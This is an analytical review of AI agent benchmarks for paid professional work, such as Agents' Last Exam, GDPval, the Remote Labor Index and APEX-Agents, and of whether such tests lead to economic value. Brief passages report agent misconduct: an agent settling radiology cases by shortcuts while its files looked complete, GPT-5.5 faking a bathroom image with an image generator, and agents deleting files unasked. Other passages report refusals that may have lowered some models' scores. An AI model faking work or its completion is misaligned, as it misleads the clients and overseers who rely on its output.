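The first two rows add up to 78%. Missing domain knowledge accounts for a quarter of the failures, fewer than wrong strategy, which doesn't really support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that it is the main bottleneck. They also instructed GPT-4o to choose that category whenever a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, which is a generous definition. In nearly one failure in five, the agent stopped early or left out a required part of the task.

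In one animation task, Opus 4.7 had to make a character repeat the movements in a video of about 13.6 seconds. It delivered about four seconds, toned down the movements to keep the figure from distorting, and scored 0.43. In a music task, it had to turn a recording into a printed orchestral score and a digital music file. It exported the music file, but the grader could not confirm the printed score or a required screenshot, so it received zero.

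A failure on a radiology task is more worrying because a supervisor would have had to go back to the X-rays to notice it. Two readers had each marked the same abnormality on nine chest X-rays, and the agent had to choose the better marking in each case. It looked closely at only a few images and decided the rest from the coordinates of the markings and rules of thumb. All three files it handed in covered all nine patients, so the work looked finished, but it scored 0.33.

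### Model or harness

Sun and colleagues find that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. When they kept OpenClaw as the harness and changed the model, the overall pass rate ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. Five harnesses running GPT-5.5 scored within 4.9 points of each other, and three running Opus 4.7 scored within 7.2 points.

The ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. The 4.3% is from Grok 4.3, which few people would choose for this work. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score within seven points of each other, and Opus 4.7's score varies by about that much between harnesses. For someone choosing among leading models, the harness may matter about as much as the model.

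One pair of results in the same table suggests a much larger harness effect. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw but only 7.2% in Codex, although OpenAI makes both the model and Codex. A fault in those Codex runs may explain the gap, since Codex did very well with GPT-5.5. The harness comparisons behind the "three times" estimate use only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so they exclude this gap.

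More recent results fit the original finding better. On the revised task set, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% in both Codex and Claude Code.

### Scores since June

OpenAI included ALE in its announcement of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.6% of the 152 tasks, according to Berkeley RDI. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the original tasks, *Agents' Last Exam*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2%, GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% and GPT-6 Sol at 32.2%. The best pass rate on the original set rose by about 14 points within a few months.

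The cost per passed task also fell. The Opus 5.5 run cost $1,340, or about $23 per passed task, a third of the figure for Fable 5 in June. The GPT-6 Sol run cost $318, or about $6.50 per passed task, less than half the figure for Codex with GPT-5.5.

The group has since replaced the original set with version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has the newest scores, from late November. The table shows the pass rate and mean score for the top four models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

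| Model and harness | Original set | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, ALE-Claw | – | 45.9 / 77.4 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro, Kimi Code | – | 43.4 / 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 38.2 / 63.2 | 43.4 / 71.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 34.2 / 59.3 | 42.6 / 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 30.6 / 53.6 | 30.3 / 48.4 |

Meta's Muse Wonder is eighth, at 38.5%.

Some of the apparent progress comes from the change of tasks. Opus 5.5 scored five points higher on the new set than on the old one, and GPT-6 Astra scored eight points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the new set, though its two runs used different effort settings. Scores on one set can't be easily converted into scores on the other, so the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% is not a single trend.

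The order at the top is also uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56 of the 122 tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 passed 53 each, and GPT-6 Astra passed 52. If the tasks were a random sample of professional work, the standard error of a pass rate near 46% would be about 4.5 points, larger than the gap between first and fourth place.

Companies also report different measures under the same name. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* page, which collects published scores, ranks Google DeepMind's result of 75.8% first and the 43.2% from Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, fourth. Google DeepMind's figure is a mean score, while Moonshot's appears to be a pass rate. The page also shows a rise of 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November, which is the difference between these two figures. Anyone who takes 75.8% for a pass rate will think agents can complete three quarters of the tasks, but the best agent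 fully completes fewer than half.

Neither of Snorkel AI's leaderboards gives scores by tier, so they don't show how the newer models do on the hardest tasks. Some of those tasks are still in use, including one on company filings and one on circuit-board design. If version 1.1 had kept all 38 of the hardest tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon would need a mean score of at least 27% on them to reach 77.4% overall, even with perfect scores on everything else. The best score on that tier in the June table was 12.8%, so either agents have improved a good deal on the hardest tasks or version 1.1 has fewer of them.

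### Objections to the tasks and graders

When Yiyou Sun presented the benchmark, a listener asked how a grader can be fair when a task, such as planning a cutting path, has many correct solutions. Sun replied that experts set an acceptable range for numerical answers, and that for a cutting path the grader checks conditions, such as the absence of collisions, rather than one particular route. Other tasks have a list of acceptable answers. His reply is a good answer for milling, but a weaker one for tasks where the experts have not thought of every acceptable answer. A second expert might then fail a task that the first one wrote.

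Yiyou Sun agreed that developers will train models on the tasks, but he expects their scores to drop when the next batch arrives. Changing the tasks protects future scores more than current ones, since a company can announce its result months before the change. According to Snorkel AI, the group also gives AI companies full records of their agents' runs so they can find out what went wrong. The records help companies improve their agents, but they also make it easier to improve on these particular tasks.

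Agents may still be able to get some answers even though the reference folder is hidden, because some tasks take their labels or reference results from public papers and datasets. Agents can search the web for this material, and a model might have seen it in training. The graders include checks against shortcuts, but an answer the agent remembers can look just like one it worked out.

The benchmark's promoters sometimes describe the grading as stricter than it is. Snorkel AI says that ALE uses deterministic graders and no AI judges, but according to the paper, 6.8% of the published workflows use a language model as a judge, mostly for images and video. The model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and ordinary code turns the answers into a score, which is better than asking the model for an overall opinion. But some of the questions still require a lot of judgement, such as whether a repaired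 object is "coherent and complete enough to pass". One task that relies on such questions is a game-copying task much like the one Yiyou Sun gave as an example of verifiable design.

The claim that only the result counts has exceptions too. One audio task requires a screenshot as evidence that the agent worked in music software, and the failed orchestral task requires a picture of the notation program. These checks make cheating harder, but an agent that produced the right sound or sheet music by other means could still get zero.

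Coverage is thin in many fields. Of the 122 tasks in version 1.1, 57 belong to business and finance, computing and mathematics, or health and medicine. The social sciences have one task, and education and law have two each, so a single task can move an agent's pass rate in law by 50 percentage points. The public tasks seem to represent the full pool reasonably well at the cluster level. When Sun and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the full pool, its pass rates by cluster correlated strongly with those on the public set (r = 0.89). The full-pool rates were mostly higher because the private pool has more of the easier tasks. The Berkeley group plans to expand the benchmark to 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026, with more in every subfield.

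## Other tests of paid work, and why their results differ

Agents' Last Exam is one of several recent tests of paid computer work, and agents' results on the others vary widely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 71% of tasks in GDPval. The same model completed 23% of the tasks in APEX-Agents and 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The three runs used different effort settings, but these probably account for little of the gap. The tests also contain different kinds of work and mark it differently.

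### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mainly digital occupations with high total pay from nine sectors, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, and experts reviewed each task about five times.

The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The agent receives a written request, usually with reference files, and must return a finished product. In one task that Brand and Burnham describe, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and prepares a quote for a customer. It gets the customer's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns a spreadsheet.

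An expert from the same occupation then compares the agent's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Each comparison took over an hour. For the first results, every model attempted the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest initial score, at 47.6%, partly because experts liked its layouts. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Its win rate rose by five points when OpenAI added a prompt telling it to check its files thoroughly, especially their formatting. Good formatting is useful to clients, but readers can also mistake it for accuracy. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which version came from a model, since Grok's work occasionally included its name.

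By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the top score to 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of that model, lists several other tests of professional work but not GDPval. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares the models' outputs with each other and not with a professional's. Its ratings therefore rank the models but don't show how often any of them matches a professional. In early June, Claude Opus 4.8 was rated 1890 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1769. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means the judge would prefer Opus 4.8 about two times in three. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Fable 5.

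### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI. One of its senior authors is Alexandr Wang, who was then at Scale and is now Meta's AI chief. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The final set has 240 projects, most of them jobs that clients had paid for. The others include work that the researchers commissioned themselves. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, but half took less than 11.5.

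The researchers left out work that depends on talking to a client or working in a team, as well as anything that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. As a result, the test is mostly design, animation, architecture, audio and similar work. In one project, which took a freelancer 60 hours, the agent gets photographs of a pair of earbuds and has to produce a 3D model and five animations of the product's features.

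The agent receives the client's brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that a majority of evaluators accept. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but people who reject almost everything will nearly always agree. They spent an average of only 11 minutes on each evaluation, so they could have missed faults that a client would find later.

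Manus, the best agent in the first results, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some videos were far too short, for example eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), both gave 16.1% for Fable 5. According to the Chinese report, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models on the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which has no scores for models released in the autumn.

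The agents tested in July had a much better setup than the first ones. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July they had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when needed and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better setup. More time and software were not enough by themselves to produce that rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4% with a much longer time limit and more programs than the first agents had.

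### APEX-Agents

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, tested agents in simulated workplaces. They built the test at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI systems. The company also licenses datasets of tasks from the same network of experts, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. It therefore has a commercial interest in developers caring about this kind of work.

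To create each workplace, a team of bankers, consultants or lawyers took roles such as partner and analyst and spent five to ten days on an invented project, with another expert playing the client. The agent works with the emails, drafts and spreadsheets they produced, an average of 166 files per workplace. Ten of the 33 workplaces are in investment banking, 11 in management consulting and 12 in corporate law. The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. As they wrote, they tested the tasks on leading agents and revised them to make them harder.

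The agent receives one instruction and access to the workplace, which has mail, a calendar and office software but no web search. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in a valuation model and earnings in the annual accounts. About 88% of the tasks require only a message in reply, and the rest require a new or edited file. Experts who did a sample of the tasks took about 1.4 hours per task.

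Every task has a list of criteria, four on average, and an agent passes only if its answer meets all of them. The model Gemini 3 Flash checks the answer against each criterion. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 98.5% of 747 checks.

Gemini 3 Flash also had the best first result, passing 24.0% of the tasks and meeting 39.5% of the criteria on average. GPT-5.2's pass rate was one percentage point lower. In eight attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 passed 40% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. In 36 of the 30,720 runs, agents deleted files although no task called for it.

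Claude Opus 4.6 raised the top score on APEX–Agents to 30% in February. *Introducing APEX–Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Datta and Vidgen, 2026) presented a revised version in September. Experts audited the tasks again, and a new judge gives no credit for offering several answers instead of choosing one (Mercor, 2026). On this version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later listed Gemini 4 Argon first, at 82.4%.

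Mercor now ranks agents by the average share of criteria they meet, so the January figure comparable to Gemini 4 Argon's 82.4% is Gemini 3 Flash's 39.5% average, not its 24.0% pass rate. As with the mean scores on Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate is lower than the average. If each task had four criteria and an agent met each one independently 82.4% of the time, it would pass 46% of tasks. An agent's mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, though, which raises the pass rate. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash gives about 2%, but its actual pass rate was 24%. Gemini 4 Argon's pass rate is therefore probably between 46% and 82%.

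### One wrong formula, marked three ways

Suppose an investor asks an agent for a spreadsheet that values a small hotel. The agent builds a clear, well-organised model whose only error is that the formula for yearly costs leaves out the row for repairs. The spreadsheet therefore values the hotel at $5.2 million instead of $4.8 million.

Suppose the APEX-Agents criteria cover the hotel's value, its fifth-year revenue, the discount rate and the loan size, and only the value is wrong.

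| Test | The marker catches the error | The marker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Probably a loss, but a tie or a win if the professional's version has worse faults | A win if the expert prefers the agent's version |
| Remote Labor Index | Rejected | Accepted if the rest satisfies the brief |
| APEX-Agents | No pass, with 75% of the criteria met | A pass, with 100% of the criteria met |

In GDPval, the expert sees two different values for the hotel and has time to find out why, but doesn't know which version is the professional's and might trust the tidier one. In the Remote Labor Index, the evaluators know that the freelancer's version is the reference, so a different total should make them suspicious if they notice it during a fairly short inspection.

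The judge in APEX-Agents would almost certainly catch the error if the experts' list included the hotel's value. If the experts listed only the other three items and one more that the repairs don't affect, the same spreadsheet would get full marks. If the task required only the value, the agent would get zero. Agents' Last Exam, which compares a file with reference values, would probably give partial credit but no pass.

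The investor could overpay by $400,000 in each of these cases, but none of the main scores reflects the size of that loss. Patwardhan and colleagues come closest by separately rating how serious GPT-5's failures were.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The different standards of success probably don't explain the gap. In GDPval, experts judge whether they prefer the agent's version, while in the Remote Labor Index, evaluators judge whether it is acceptable as finished work. GPT-5 would probably have scored higher in GDPval if experts had been asked whether its work was acceptable. It lost about 61% of its comparisons, but most of the losing versions were still usable, and experts rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. Assuming that the versions that didn't lose were usable too, only about 18% of its work was unfit for use.

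The all-or-nothing scoring in APEX-Agents has a clearer effect. GPT-5.2 met 38.7% of the criteria on average but passed 23.0% of the tasks. Giving partial credit would close about a third of the gap between its APEX-Agents and GDPval scores.

Some of the remaining difference in results probably comes from whether the agent has to find the right information. A GDPval request usually includes what the agent needs to know, and experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter requests, which left out details such as where in the files to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find the relevant file among duplicates and documents from unrelated projects.

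*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks with vague requests, misleading details and tools they have to discover. GPT-5 scored 46%. The test doesn't include the same tasks without these difficulties, so the GDPval experiment is better evidence that missing context lowers scores.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents a brief and files that contain everything they need, so missing context can't explain its results. Task length doesn't explain them well either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer. GPT-5.2 also did worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though the tasks in APEX-Agents are much shorter.

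The kind of product seems to matter more. An agent can write a memo or a spreadsheet without looking at a screen, but it has to watch an animation to know whether it works. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. The available software makes this harder. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux desktop, so agents have to use free programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

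Scores also depend on which tasks the test designers choose. The experts behind APEX-Agents made their tasks harder after seeing what agents could do, which partly explains the low first score. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject choosing fields by their share of GDP. They expect early AI revenue to come mainly from a few sectors where advanced models pay off most, so they test chip design, quantitative trading and similar fields and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November. A model could score this low on GDPx and still score high on GDPval, because the two tests sample different work.

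Automatic marking can also distort results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its acceptance rate for older models roughly matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened its crude 3D model would have noticed.

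GDPval's automatic grader, which has to choose the better of two versions, agrees with experts 66% of the time. The judge in APEX-Agents agrees with experts much more often, probably because its task is easier. It mostly checks whether an answer contains particular facts.

### What agents can complete, and where the tests conflict

Together, the tests support the conclusion that the best agents can often complete a self-contained piece of office work that would take a professional a few hours, provided that the necessary information is available and the result is a text, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. GDPval, which uses human graders, and APEX-Agents, which uses an automatic one, both support this, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a single grading method. The best agent's pass rate was 46% on Agents' Last Exam, which has more specialized tasks, and this suggests that agents are still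 far from reliable.

Agents are much less reliable when the client wants a finished animation, building design or 3D model. In July, the best agent still failed about five out of six projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even in 2025, though, agents matched freelancers on some sound effects, logos and simple data visualizations. Song's phrase "next frontier" therefore fits product animation better than memo drafting.

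These findings cover only work that starts with one instruction and ends with one delivery. In all three tests, the agent can't ask the client what a vague phrase means or get comments on a first draft. Brand and Burnham therefore expect agents with higher scores to be more useful as assistants on separate tasks, but they don't expect the scores to show that agents could take over a whole job.

The tests conflict on whether longer tasks are harder for agents. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The Remote Labor Index shows no such decline, but its evidence is thin, because human evaluators accepted only 20 projects from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.5, which are very few to divide into groups by length. Another possible explanation is that longer tasks are harder within one kind of work, such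 as writing reports, but length predicts little about difficulty when a test mixes music, code and architecture.

The results conflict more sharply for two models. On Agents' Last Exam in June, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code had nearly the same pass rate (24% and 22%). On the Remote Labor Index a month later, with modified versions of the same two harnesses, Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, a difference too large to be chance.

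Fable 5 may be better at visual work, which makes up much more of the Remote Labor Index than of Agents' Last Exam. Safety refusals may also have lowered its score on Agents' Last Exam, as they did for some Claude models in the life sciences. Its larger budget on the Remote Labor Index could have helped, although Fable 5 is more expensive, so the extra money may have bought little additional work. The published scores aren't enough to separate these explanations, so a company choosing between the two models would have to try both on its own work.

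## Whether better tests lead to economic value

Sun and colleagues hope that Agents' Last Exam (ALE) will help turn success on benchmarks into effects on GDP. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI's gains on benchmarks have not led to economically meaningful use in many professions.
2. The gap is largely an evaluation problem, because the field lacks good tests of professional work.
3. Once a field has a trusted test with verifiable answers, progress speeds up and deployment often follows, as with ImageNet in computer vision.
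4. An agent that passes such a test is ready to do the profession's work.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. For instance, good tests might speed up research even if companies are slow to adopt agents for reasons unrelated to testing.

### Revenue, productivity and national output

AI companies' sales show that many customers find the technology worth paying for. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Its run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, had reached $81 billion by November (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). Even if all that money came from American customers, it would equal only about 0.25% of US GDP.

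Much of the growth comes from programming. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* attributes it largely to the popularity of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve. It also reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain no human-written code.

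Controlled trials measure how much customers gain more directly than sales do, though most tested assistants that a person guides step by step, not agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarizes several. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14–15% on average and by 34% for novices, and a coding assistant raised programmers' output by 26% in field experiments. But consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to get the right answer, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

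The evidence on experienced programmers has shifted within a year. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 developers working on projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

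In a second trial, which began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task completion time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

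Other studies of programming don't agree either. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some field experiments found no significant change in the number of accepted code changes, while others found a clear rise. One reason is that researchers measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures related to productivity across the literature, while a typical study used five.

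Faster coding can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data are observational, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. Still, the time spent checking work and the damage from unnoticed failures are most likely to cancel out what delegation saves.

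Outside software, few companies have noticed an effect from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

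*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 finance executives about how much AI had changed their firms' revenue and headcount, and calculated productivity from the answers. The average productivity gain was 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' forecasts implied 1.8% for 2026. The executives gave higher figures when asked about productivity directly, perhaps because some improvements take time to bring in revenue.

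The two surveys are compatible, because if one firm in ten gained 6% and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.6%. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI well, according to Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), a Chinese business report. Both surveys ended by early 2026, so they don't cover the much stronger agents released since.

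*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effect on productivity across the US economy is small so far. US productivity growth has risen from about 1.5% to 2.2% a year, but *Understanding AI and Productivity*, by the American think tank EIG, points out that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. Furman estimates that AI has contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Productivity has grown by roughly 14% over that period, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the growth. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is more optimistic and sees signs of AI's contribution in the revised figures published by March 2026.

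AI-related developments could be driving about a third of US economic growth, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). This is consistent with a small productivity effect, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs helps anyone work better.

Forecasts differ far more than these measurements. As Yotzov and colleagues report, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, while Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expect 1.5 percentage points every year. Their measures of productivity differ somewhat, but that can't explain such a gap. Acemoglu's method comes down to a simple product:

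productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI takes on 5% of tasks, weighted by value, and saves 14% on each, the gain is 0.7% (5% × 14%). If it takes on 20% and saves 25%, the gain is 5%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Acemoglu's forecast differs greatly from that of two other economists, Aghion and Bunel, because they used different inputs in the same formula. A test such as ALE gives some information about the share of tasks that agents could do, but little about the saving on each.

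Sun and colleagues are therefore right about the economy as a whole and about most companies, but their premise no longer fits programming. It also fits finance less well than they suggest, since executives at financial firms in the American survey expected AI to raise productivity by more than 2% in 2026. Manufacturing is a better example, because executives there reported smaller gains and, according to Yiyou Sun, no agent in June had fully passed the ALE tasks that lead from a blueprint to a mould simulation and a cutting path.

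### Other reasons for the gap

Several rival explanations of the gap imply that much of it would remain even if every profession had an excellent test. The best-known is in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adoption, which they argue can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories, for example, gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. If AI follows this course, better benchmarks will mainly speed up the invention of methods, which is already fast.

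Much of the survey evidence fits this view. The median large firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median spending per employee was $258. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise data, found that six months after a company adopted the product, some groups of workers still used it much more intensively than others. Furman thinks companies are using only a small part of what current models can do, so productivity could keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

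Early adopters may even become less productive for a while, because they pay for training and reorganisation before they see any benefit. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. But ICLE's *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) notes that flat national figures are just as compatible with AI having only modest long-run effects. Coding agents also count against the slow-adoption view, since they became a business worth billions of dollars within about two years. Programmers can often choose their own tools and run the result immediately, which makes adoption easier than in a hospital or a bank.

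Sun and colleagues could reply that adoption is slow partly because buyers don't know what agents can do. Some evidence supports this. In the American survey, firms that were not investing in AI often gave uncertain capabilities and immature technology as reasons. Baslandze and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff, who found that firms adopted more AI after receiving information about its potential to raise productivity. Credible test results might have the same effect. But the surveyed firms also named untrained staff and privacy, which benchmarks don't address.

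Agents may also lack knowledge that exists only inside a company. ALE's tasks come with enough information to solve them, but at work, an agent may need to know things nobody has written down, such as which supplier's measurements are unreliable or why a client rejected last year's design. METR's first trial offers some support for this explanation, because the developers knew their projects far better than the AI did. But they presumably still had that advantage in the second trial, when the results pointed towards a speedup.

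Sun and colleagues attribute many of the failures on ALE to missing domain knowledge, meaning general knowledge of a trade, such as how to set up a mould simulation. Developers can train a model on that knowledge, and a benchmark may encourage them to, but the benchmark can't supply one client's unwritten preferences.

A related difficulty is learning on the job. A paralegal who is corrected on Monday should not repeat the mistake on Tuesday, but Snorkel AI notes that most agent benchmarks start each task with no memory of the previous one. The Berkeley group removed long-term memory and user preferences from ALE-Claw, its own harness, because tests of single tasks don't require them. This difficulty is partly an evaluation problem, and Parth Asawa, a Berkeley doctoral student, has created Continual Learning Bench to measure how agents learn over a series of tasks.

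Companies have good reason to wait to adopt unreliable agents, however good the tests are. If an agent gets the monthly accounts right three times out of four, someone has to check them every month. A good benchmark can reveal this problem, but developers still have to solve it.

Companies also need to know who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its filing for a stock-market listing that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that contractual limits on liability may not hold, that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace, and that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

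If an agent at a construction company orders $300,000 of the wrong steel, the company will want to know whether the order is binding and whether it can recover the money. A benchmark score of 95% wouldn't resolve either legal question, though test results could help an insurer estimate how often such mistakes happen. On the other hand, companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a filing, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold while these questions were unresolved. Liability probably matters more for orders and diagnoses than for code that a programmer reviews.

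Finally, some of the benefit may never appear in economic figures. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers. About 52% used generative AI at work, and it reduced working time by 3.8%, but the workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. They mostly took the time as leisure during working hours, which benefits them but would not show up in their employers' sales or in GDP.

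Given these explanations, the phrase "largely an evaluation problem" is too strong. Missing tests probably matter most in fields such as mould design, where developers have had no target and buyers have had no evidence. A new benchmark is unlikely to change much in a bank that already has capable tools but uses them for only an hour a week.

### ImageNet and programming

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Starting in 2010, researchers competed every year to build the program that best named the objects in them. In 2012 a neural network reduced the error rate from about 26% to about 15%, and within a few years almost the whole field had adopted the method. Image recognition then spread to phones, factories and hospitals, so the order of events fits Sun and colleagues' account.

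But ImageNet was also a training set, with more than a million labelled images, and the winning network relied on graphics processors that had only recently become fast enough. ALE has only about 150 public tasks, and nobody may train on the reference answers. Developers can therefore use it to see where their agents fail, but it doesn't supply training data as ImageNet did.

Yiyou Sun expects AI companies to supply the data themselves. In his account, they adopt a well-defined benchmark, collect training data to improve their scores, announce a record and start again. This seems a fair description of the industry, but it means progress in a field depends on whether companies think it is worth the expense.

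Programming is the best recent example of a test followed by deployment. The benchmark SWE-bench gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on its solution. Scores rose quickly, and coding agents became the industry's great commercial success. The benchmark may have contributed, but there is also a huge amount of public code to train on, programs can check much of the work automatically, and AI companies employ thousands of programmers who want better tools. These advantages made a good benchmark easy to build and would have helped coding agents even without one.

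Sun and colleagues' introduction begins with AI's mastery of world-champion games, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, which are counterexamples to the idea that better tests lead to economic value. All three have clear, widely used tests, and progress was fast, but the direct economic effect was small because few people pay to have an olympiad problem solved. The claim that tests lead to progress therefore looks well supported, but whether progress leads to deployment depends on what the test contains. This favours ALE, whose tasks come from paid work.

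ALE could also provide better evidence than these historical cases. Milling and mould design lack most of programming's advantages, so if agents' scores in those fields rose sharply and sales to manufacturers followed, that would be hard to explain without the benchmark. The rise in overall scores since June doesn't show that the benchmark had an effect, because the models were improving at many things at once.

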